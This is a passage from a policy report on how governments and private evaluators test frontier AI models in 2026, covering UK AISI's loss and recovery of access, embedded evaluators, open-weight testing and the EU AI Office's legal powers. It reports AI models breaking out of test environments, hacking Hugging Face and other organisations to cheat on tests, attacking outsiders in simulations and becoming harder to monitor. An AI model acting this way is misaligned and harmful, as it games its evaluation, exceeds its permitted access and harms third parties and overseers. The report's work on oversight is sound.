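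AISI is also part of a government department, so it has no more formal independence than CAISI, but it has had more freedom in practice. It kept publishing through the summer, even about its own failure in July.

### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. AISI did not receive it, and this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The Financial Times first reported this, and Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

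Anthropic did not directly explain why it had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its launch post said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to admit more partners, including foreign ones. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). AISI had been testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week.

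On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

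On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that AISI could again have unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of this sequence rests on people who did not give their names:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it |
| The White House asked both companies to wait for a US review | A senior US official and a second person told Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, all without being named |
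| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House | Press reports only; Anthropic declined to comment |
| Washington reversed the request | The Telegraph; the companies and Trump's representatives gave Reuters no immediate response |

It is fairly certain that the White House approached the companies, since officials on both sides of the Atlantic confirmed it, but it is less clear whether it made a request or gave an order. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, uses "asked", whereas Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop. It was probably a request, because nobody has produced a letter or cited a legal power, whereas both sides did so in June.

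The explanation for Mythos 5.1 is weaker. Anthropic held the model back more than three weeks before Politico's story. The White House may have privately asked it to by then, and Anthropic's remark about needing to coordinate with the government supports this. But the senior official's claim that the policy covered every new frontier model is hard to reconcile with other events. AISI had tested Fable 5 before its launch in June and had GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. Perhaps American agencies had already finished with those models, or perhaps the policy was newer and less consistent than the official suggested. Anthropic also had its own reason for caution, because its models had escaped AISI's control only weeks earlier.

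Some coverage went further than the evidence. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get access to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic had launched the first and OpenAI the other two on 22 September, two days before the request to delay sharing became public. AISI may well have missed the chance to test them early, but the request could not keep it from using products already on the market.

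The official's reason has some merit, because a model that finds security flaws quickly is also useful to attackers, and a government might reasonably want to repair its own systems before more people have it. However, a handful of allied testers adds little to that risk compared with more than 100 American companies and agencies, although the July incident made the official's argument easier to defend. Chatham House had already criticised the June restrictions for cutting off foreign safety institutes. It argued that cutting them off did nothing to slow development and left allies with less shared evidence for a crisis that would affect them all.

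Nor could the companies treat the request as an ordinary favour they were free to refuse. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the company was contesting in court. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome of the June dispute as a "fragile truce". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that in late June the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and that OpenAI did so at first. According to RUSI, the government can also command what a company offers voluntarily.

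### Why Washington reversed, and what followed

The Telegraph credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Butcher, who relays the story, calls the result a big win for Britain. That may be right, but the White House has given no public reason, and the story flatters Narayan. American agencies may simply have finished reviewing the September models, in which case Washington gave up very little.

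The politics were also changing. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. In the story The Straits Times carried, Reuters interpreted the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work. The governments still disagreed about regulation. Narayan was due to give a speech the day after the reversal became public, arguing that companies could not regulate themselves, while Trump maintained that they largely should.

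AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, with the model's cyber safeguards off, so OpenAI was evidently cooperating again. This does not show that AISI had the model before launch, and it is not evidence about Anthropic's November releases. But Anthropic and AISI published companion analyses of the July incident on 23 October, which suggests that they kept working together after both the incident and the request.

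The reversal restored AISI's access but did not make that access more secure. The executive order's American preview remains, and no public agreement prevents the White House from repeating the request. Britain regained access because it had bargaining power as a close ally with the best-funded institute of its kind. Kenya or Chile would have much less. Even the EU lost access to Mythos in June, although the European AI Office has a legal right to demand access.

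### Private evaluators inside the companies

While governments argued over access, Anthropic and OpenAI gave private testers more of it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, an American non-profit, had access similar to an employee's. In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deception, while Transluce and Goodfire study what happens inside them.

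| | AISI | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, often with safeguards off, and some internal monitors | Employee-like access for six people | A scope agreed with each organisation |
| Who can withhold access | The developer, and in practice Washington | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Publication | Publishes its own reports | Anthropic has no veto | They publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
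| Redaction | Terms unclear | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

On paper, METR has the strongest position. Its staff can examine both how Anthropic makes decisions and how a finished model behaves, and Anthropic cannot suppress their conclusions. Anthropic's other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The power to redact matters less if it really is narrow, but outsiders cannot see what a company has removed. OpenAI's right to request a delay could also matter a good deal, because a report that arrives a month after a launch comes too late to affect the release.

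AISI's right to publish is less clear. Its report on GPT-6 Astra was unwelcome enough to OpenAI that the company might have blocked it if it could, which suggests that AISI has at least some freedom to publish. But AISI also gives developers private reports, and the public can't know what those leave out.

METR's staff work at Anthropic because the company invited them. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have more power. They work for an authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot remove them. If METR's staff find a dangerous flaw, they can tell Anthropic and then the public, which is roughly what AISI can do.

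The new evaluators avoid one of AISI's difficulties, because a White House request to keep models from British officials does not apply to an American non-profit. Another order like June's could still affect them, since that order barred foreign nationals wherever they worked, and private evaluators employ foreigners too.

So far, embedded assessors have added to government testing rather than replaced it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, and AISI wants METR to review its July failure. The release of Mythos 5.1 suggests how outside assessors could replace government testing. Jones writes that Anthropic gave access to American "vetting organisations" but not to AISI, although Anthropic's own phrase, "US organisations", may just mean approved users. A developer that already has METR working inside the company could more easily tell a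 foreign government that its tests are unnecessary.

That would be a poor exchange for the government. METR lacks a state's secret knowledge of security threats, does not answer to voters, and chooses its own questions. A country worried about how a model behaves in its own language, or about attacks on its power grid, cannot require METR, an American non-profit, to investigate. Most countries, however, have no access to lose, so a published report from inside Anthropic gives them information they would not otherwise have.

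### What anyone can test

Two kinds of model need no permission from a developer or from Washington: those on public sale and those with published parameters.

An institute in Nairobi or Santiago with a paid account could have found what Amazon reported about Fable 5. The model was on general sale from 9 June, and Amazon's technique needed only prompts, although Amazon is a Glasswing partner and may have had privileged access. The institute could also submit its result through HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where Anthropic has opened a scheme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but Anthropic would still decide what to do with the report.

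Tests of this kind are better for evaluating safeguards than capabilities. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic notifies the user when this happens, but a careless automated test could score the older model's answers as Fable 5's. The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which would deter an institute whose questions draw on secret information about weapons. Public access was also no more reliable for foreign testers than private access in June, when everybody lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

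Open-weight models are a firmer basis for independent work because no government or company can take back the parameters once an institute has downloaded them. Testers can run a model as many times as they can afford, examine its internal calculations, and make a helpful-only version by training away its refusals. The main costs are hardware and staff who can use it.

An open-weight model can help check claims about a closed one. Anthropic's claim that the June finding was minor rests partly on its report that Kimi K2.7 could do the same things. An institute with a copy of Kimi K2.7 and the details of Amazon's report could repeat that comparison without Anthropic's help or the US government's consent.

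How well open models can stand in for closed ones depends on the gap between them. AISI estimated that two leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. RUSI cautions that people widely cite such estimates despite doubts about the evidence. It agrees that the gap has narrowed, with some open models approaching the frontier on cyber tests, but it thinks closed models are still better at the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw.

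A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber capability doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead is about 1.8 times as capable by AISI's measure, and a model seven months ahead is about 2.8 times as capable. At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, the same lags give 1.4 and 1.8 times. A country that relied on open models would see the overall trend but could badly underestimate the newest closed systems.

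It would also miss whatever depends on a company's own training and safeguards. Testing Kimi K2.7 can't show whether Anthropic's classifiers work, whether OpenAI's internal monitors catch a misbehaving agent, or whether GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessor to attack strangers. A finding about an open model also gives the tester little influence over that model, because its developer can improve the next version but cannot repair or recall the copies people have already downloaded.

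Testing before release has limits, and RUSI warns against treating it as a mark of quality. Developers admit that many of their pre-release tests use harmless stand-ins for real attacks and that results vary with the tools a model has. Months of study after release can uncover things that a hurried week of testing beforehand would miss. But a model like Mythos 5.1 is neither on general sale nor open-weight, so an institute that needs to know what it can do still has to ask the developer for access.

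## The European AI Office: testing backed by law

Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, has been able to demand access to frontier models for testing, and developers that refuse can be fined. Of the 20 middle powers that Schwab and colleagues examined, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. By early December, the AI Office had publicly used only the mildest of its powers, requesting information.

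### Which models the law covers

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, is large enough to affect the EU market or public safety, health or rights, and can spread through the products built on a model. The Commission's examples, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

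The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two ways a model can fall into this class. The law presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computation implies, and the Commission decides.

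The European threshold is a tenth of the one in California's Senate Bill 53, and Mistral's Large 4 probably exceeds it. The EU's strictest rules would therefore apply to its own leading developer as well as to American and Chinese companies.

The duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, whether as a download, through a paid API or inside another product. A model with systemic risk is not exempt even if its parameters are public. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

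### From the duty to test to the fine

Developers of these models have four extra duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces from the Act:

- They must evaluate the model by standardised, up-to-date methods, which include attacking it to find its weaknesses, and document the results.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
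- They must protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

The developer does this testing itself or has somebody else do it. The AI Office's role is to check the work, using its powers under Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the Act.

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the documents it has to keep and any other information needed to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

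Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. It first has to consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests and ask for access through the developer's software interface or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover the helpful-only versions that AISI uses, although the article does not mention them.

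Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The legal term is "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so the AI Office needs to be good at testing before it can order a safety fix. If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can settle the case by making them binding, without issuing an order. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases in which companies promise to change their conduct and the Commission closes the case without finding that they broke the law.

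The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3 per cent is only €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 5 per cent of its turnover. The maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so the smaller the company, the larger the share of its turnover it could be fined.

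Using the previous year's turnover favours companies that are growing fast. If a developer's sales have tripled since then, the largest possible fine is 1 per cent of its current sales. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but the current Article 101 applies the full 3 per cent to those refusals too. Before fining a company, the Commission has to show intent or negligence and hear the company's side. It must also fit the fine to the gravity and length of the offence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

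### The Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves open questions such as how many tests are enough and who should run them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the details. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Christoph calls Meta the most prominent developer that has not signed.

The Code's rules on outside testers matter most here. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that signatories must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They must also give the AI Office any outside evaluation reports they have, along with their own report on the model. Unlike a company that volunteers a model to AISI, a signatory has committed to outside testing, although it can generally choose the tester.

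The Act applies to everyone, but the Code binds only its signatories because it is one way of showing compliance with the Act. Companies can use it for this purpose until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard with legal weight) replaces it. Meta still has to evaluate its models and reduce their risks, but it can use other methods if it persuades the Commission that they are adequate.

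Signing the Code has some advantages. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and has told other companies to expect more questions. The Commission also has to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. For the first year, until its enforcement powers began, the AI Office treated signatories that fell short as acting in good faith.

### When a developer will obey

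A developer that dislikes a rule can obey it, leave the market and lose the profit it makes there, or break the rule and risk punishment. If it thinks only about money, it will obey when compliance costs less than leaving or risking punishment.

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU, where it makes €1 billion a year in profit. Complying with the rule would cost it €100 million a year in staff, outside tests and delayed launches. If it expects a 25 per cent chance of the maximum fine of €600 million (3 per cent of turnover) and a 10 per cent chance of losing the EU market for a year, ignoring the rule has an expected cost of €250 million. If it thinks those chances are 5 per cent and 1 per cent, the expected cost is €40 million, which is less than the cost of complying.

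Now suppose a small country, where the same developer earns €10 million a year, writes a similar law. The country probably can't collect a large fine from a company with no local assets, so its only real threat is to exclude the developer from its market, which the developer considers 10 per cent likely. The country could require its own tests, which would cost the developer €30 million, or accept the European ones and ask for extra paperwork costing €500,000. All of these numbers are invented to show which quantities matter.

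| Rule | Cost of obeying | Cost of leaving | Expected cost of ignoring it | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, enforcement likely | €100m | €1,000m | €250m | Obey |
| EU, enforcement doubtful | €100m | €1,000m | €40m | Ignore |
| Small country, its own tests | €30m | €10m | €1m | Ignore, and leave if pressed |
| Small country, European tests accepted | €0.5m | €10m | €1m | Obey |

The EU's market is the same size in the first two rows, but the developer chooses differently because its opinion of the AI Office has changed. In a small country, the developer would leave rather than comply, even if enforcement were certain. Such a country can still get concessions that require little of the developer, and it does best by asking for something the developer has already produced for a bigger market.

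The EU's power is limited too. If the AI Office demanded a change that cost this developer more than €1 billion a year, leaving Europe would be cheaper. These figures exclude the EU's own losses from a recall, which would take the model away from European companies and security teams. The *Action Plan* treats access to frontier cyber models as a matter of European sovereignty, so a developer may reasonably doubt that the Commission would recall a model it has been trying to obtain. Some critics also expect American pressure to stop enforcement altogether.

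### Who would do the testing

The AI Office has few technical staff for the powers it holds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before those powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, gave the European Parliament a slightly higher figure of over 40, out of 140 or more staff in the whole office. She said most people in the unit, which she called the AI safety unit, had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). AISI has no law to enforce but more than twice as many technical staff.

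Recruitment has been slow. When the office had about 125 staff, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office planned to hire another 35 by the end of that year. The total Virkkunen later gave suggests that it fell short. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

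Outside experts can make up some of the difference. In June the Commission appointed 60 of them to the Scientific Panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and the AI Office has since named a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But most of the panel's members have other jobs in universities, and the panel can raise an alarm more easily than it can spend six weeks attacking a model. Article 92 lets the Commission pay specialists to do that work, but Christoph thinks people qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. The Commission says most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU.

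In July the Commission therefore announced that it would fund a European evaluation capacity, which it expects to be running in 2027 and which must cover cybersecurity. The new body would test models and their safeguards, warn the AI Office of new dangers, and give developers a European option when the Code requires them to use an outside evaluator. It would not be an inspectorate and could not certify that a model meets the law. Developers would presumably also be free to choose METR or another American organisation, so the new body will have to be good or convenient enough to attract them. The Commission plans to propose criteria for qualified evaluators.

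Until then, the AI Office relies heavily on what companies tell it. Pour Demain and two other groups objected to this in an open letter in November, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself. Their point is hard to dispute, because the AI Office can fine a developer for a misleading answer only if it discovers that the answer is misleading.

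### Whether the AI Office got Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models were an early test of how much influence the AI Office's powers would give it before they took effect. In spring 2026 the Office could not yet compel developers to provide access. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model without being asked. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said there had been "good exchanges" with Anthropic but nothing definite about access, according to KFGO. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came too late. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported Regnier as saying that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August.

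The EU was not fully ready to receive a model either. The Decoder reported that the Commission had not decided whether OpenAI's model should go to ENISA, the AI Office or the Commission's digital department. Anthropic did offer Mythos in June, but the EU lost it within days because of the American order.

There is no public evidence that the AI Office tested a Mythos model after August, or that it used Article 92 to demand access to one. It may have decided it did not need to, or it may have had private access. But the law would have helped it less than Regnier implied. The duties depend on a model being on the EU market, and Anthropic first released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A developer that keeps a model out of Europe can argue that the AI Office has no right to access it. Article 101 allows a fine only if the developer refused access intentionally or negligently, and the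 developer can argue that it did neither if the US government forbids the transfer.

The *Action Plan* responds to this weakness by promising guidance by the end of 2026 on how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber skills, including what to do if a foreign government cuts off that access. The guidance will not impose new obligations on developers.

### The questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

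In a July test, two OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to get onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stan reports that they did it to cheat on the test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during cyber tests. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to officials cited by Euronext.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were called "simple" requests but covered a lot, and that companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in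 the United States, Europe and Asia, which is nearly one for every member of the evaluation unit.

By mid-October the inquiry had focused on the two companies with the known incidents. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said in a speech that the office was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

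The Commission asked more questions in November. According to Uuk's summary of reporting by Maximilian Henning, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. AISI has no power to compel answers to such questions. But AISI learned from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders in simulations, whereas the AI Office was asking about incidents that the companies had already disclosed.

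On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. No investigation had therefore opened, and any fine would come later.

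This slow pace was partly deliberate. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission took a similar approach to enforcing the Digital Services Act, its rules for large online platforms. It opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023 and opened other cases later, but it issued no fines in those early cases in the first year. Christoph argues that the platforms still took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

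AI developers may react in the same way. In October and November, within three months of the first requests, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies. The AI Office had asked about external evaluation, among other subjects, and the Code already required it. But the timing is weak evidence of the Office's influence, because both companies had strong reasons of their own after the summer's escapes. The answers to the November questions would be better evidence, because the companies had to say what they had changed, but those answers are confidential.

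### Whether research is exempt

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds the same exclusion in the article on the Act's scope. Both companies' models escaped during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the AI Office cannot punish anyone for the escapes.

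The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. Article 55 supports this to some extent, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if nothing before the launch counted. A defence lawyer could answer that the duty begins only when the model goes on sale, even though the assessment must then cover risks from its development.

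The exclusion also ends when a model reaches the market. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. If Europeans could already use Sol in July, testing it was not research on an unreleased model, and OpenAI's defence is weaker than it would be for a prototype that nobody outside the company had used.

A Commission document gives limited support to the same view. Under the Act, some models do not count as on the market if a company uses them only for its own internal processes, and the European Commission (2024) explained that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. But using a model to run a business is different from testing it, so a court could accept that explanation and still exempt research.

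The dates are less of a problem for the AI Office. Its powers started in August 2026, after the escapes, but the developers' duties had applied since August 2025. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the research exclusion. If the court sides with the companies, the AI Office will be able to police the models Europeans use but will have little authority over the stage when the most alarming incidents of 2026 took place.

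### Whether European rules travel

A country outside the EU might benefit from the EU's legally backed testing without passing its own law. Companies sometimes follow European rules worldwide because running one system is cheaper than running two, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. The usual example is European data protection law. Companies rebuilt their databases and consent systems to comply with it, and then gained nothing by keeping a weaker version for other countries.

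AI may be different, Christoph argues in work summarised by Schwab and colleagues. A developer can sell the same model everywhere while giving European authorities extensive risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. Training the model is the expensive part and is already done, so keeping two sets of paperwork costs little. Christoph allows one exception. If the EU requires safety measures that change a frontier model itself, and specifies them early enough, the change could spread beyond the EU.

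Schwab and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 argument by Iradukunda, who thinks the exception covers most of what matters. The Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than to particular products built on it. Making a separate version for each market would be costly, so Iradukunda argues that signatories will treat the Code as their global standard.

The two partly describe different duties. Reports to the AI Office are easy to confine to Europe, but changes to training are not, since a developer that retrains a model to stop it helping with weapons has little reason to keep selling the old version in Brazil. Safeguards added around a model fall in between. The classifier that Anthropic built for the US government in June is separate from Fable 5, so the company could in principle have used it in only one country, but Anthropic applied it worldwide. This is a single case involving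 Anthropic's own government, but it suggests that developers may not bother to vary their safeguards by country even when they can.

Launch dates are easier to vary by region. A developer that finds a European test too slow can release its model elsewhere first. People elsewhere would then get the model before the test is finished.

For now, Christoph's account fits the evidence better, because the AI Office's known demands have all been for information. The first order under Article 93 to reduce a risk in a model would properly test Iradukunda's account. Even if the developer applied the fix everywhere, other governments might not learn what was wrong, because Article 55 requires the Commission to keep the information it obtains, including trade secrets, confidential. Kenya, for example, could get the safer model without seeing the evaluation that led to it.

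## Institutes in other countries and the network they form

Developers let AISI test unreleased models, and the AI Office has the legal power to demand access. Most other countries with a testing institute have neither that access nor that power. Since 2024 several of them have pooled their work through the Network, which runs joint tests and writes guidance for other testers.

### Nine institutes compared

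Schwab and colleagues found a body for evaluating AI in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Only the EU's body can act on its findings. The other ten are in Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. Kenya also has an institute, but they leave it out, probably because they count only bodies named in the laws and policies they mapped.

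Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's legal powers but not its budget, staff or technical skill. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of what the institutes can do. It uses the published reports of the Network's three joint tests to identify which institutes ran models themselves and to estimate how many authors each contributed. The table combines both sets of findings.

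| Country | Legal duty on developers to test | Government's main approach | Joint tests in which its institute ran models | Authors on the 2025 agent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | None | Tests by agreement with developers; sets conditions for its own suppliers | 1 | 3 |
| South Korea | Yes, under its 2025 AI law | Binding duties on AI businesses | 1 | 7 |
| Canada | None | Tests by agreement with developers | None recorded | 9 |
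| Australia | None | Rules for government use of AI | 2 | 14 |
| Singapore | None | Publishes test methods; has promised to test frontier models itself | 3 | 12 |
| France | Yes, under EU law | Leaves enforcement to the AI Office | 1 | 6 |
| Germany | Yes, under EU law | Leaves enforcement to the AI Office | Not a member | – |
| India | None | Publishes voluntary guidelines | Not a member | – |
| Kenya | None, but a bill is pending | Contributes tasks and language skills to joint tests | None recorded | 4 |

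Author counts are a rough measure of staff. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that Australia drew on researchers at CSIRO, its national science agency, for an earlier joint test, so some of its 14 authors on the agent test may work outside the institute. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has its own computing power.

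Canada plans to expand its institute under a 2026 strategy called "AI for All", and its national research council has been recruiting for work on frontier models. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect a general AI law to follow. The expert also thought Canada's voluntary code had little influence, because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

None of these institutes received Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026. France may have the best chance of testing a serious model early, since Mistral, a French company, planned to involve government authorities before it published Large 4. But that access would not help France see what Anthropic or OpenAI is about to release.

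### What the law requires in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues did their mapping between 8 June and 30 July 2026. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites, using the same search terms for every jurisdiction. They included the 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that addressed risks specific to such models, such as loss of control. They then extracted every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded that too. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

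They found 136 provisions on evaluation in sixteen jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act of 2025. One of the other four requires Brazilian courts to have the impact assessments of their own AI audited.

Ninety of the 136 provisions rely on self-assessment by the company or agency responsible for the AI system. Thirty allow for an independent evaluator, some of them as an alternative to self-assessment. Most provisions name a type of test without giving a benchmark or a pass mark, so a developer could comply with many of them by testing its own model and deciding that the model had passed. Only two provisions, one in the EU's code of practice and one in AISI's published approach, call for tests of human uplift, meaning how much a model adds to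 what a user could already do.

The researchers counted each section of a document separately in these counts, so a long guideline can add more to the total than a short, strict law. They also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which favours the EU in comparisons of how much each jurisdiction covers. They left out companies' voluntary commitments and anything on defence or national security, where AISI claims special expertise. The finding about the institutes' weak powers is more reliable than the totals because it depends on what each institute may legally do.

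### South Korea's duty and Japan's purchasing

South Korea has come closest to copying the EU. Its law, supplemented by a 2026 decree, requires "AI business operators" to assess and manage risks. The term includes companies that develop general-purpose models and companies that use them in products. Some of the duties apply before release.

The paper is inconsistent about the scope of the Korean law. Its section on evaluation counts Article 30 as a binding duty that covers developers, but its summary says no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty. Both could be true if the Korean law covers developers only as one kind of business operator, whereas the EU wrote Article 55 for developers of the riskiest models. None of the researchers read Korean fluently, so they relied on AI-assisted translation, with experts resolving the differences. South Korea is best treated as a partial exception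 to the claim that only the EU requires developers to test their models.

The EU and South Korea are also the only jurisdictions where a model's capabilities, or an official decision to designate it, can bring it under the rules. Elsewhere, a developer has to work out whether a written description fits its product. However, the Korean act's list of risks to assess covers critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, and omits weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A developer could plausibly argue that it had complied without running the tests that AISI considers most important. South Korea's institute has no enforcement powers, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that only in the EU does an assessment lead to steps that an authority can enforce.

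Japan uses its position as a customer to test AI systems. Its 2026 guideline on buying and using generative AI has check sheets of tests for government purchases. Officials verify a system before its release and again after a major update to the model. The second check is useful because developers update their models often, so a single approval would soon be out of date.

The guideline binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government, but it may have more effect than its legal status suggests. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security, which named no supplier, although everyone knew which one it meant.

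A government can refuse to buy an untested AI system, and it doesn't need to pass a law or collect a fine abroad to do so. This works less well when the seller is a local contractor that has built a chatbot on an American model. The contractor can add filters or switch to another model, but it cannot retrain the underlying model. The officials who see the test results have no power over the developer either.

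Australia's rules work in a similar way. New South Wales requires its agencies to use a 2026 framework to assess whether a system can be shut down without resisting, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. These questions are about frontier models, but the agencies that have to answer them can't see how a developer trained the model.

### The Network and the American role

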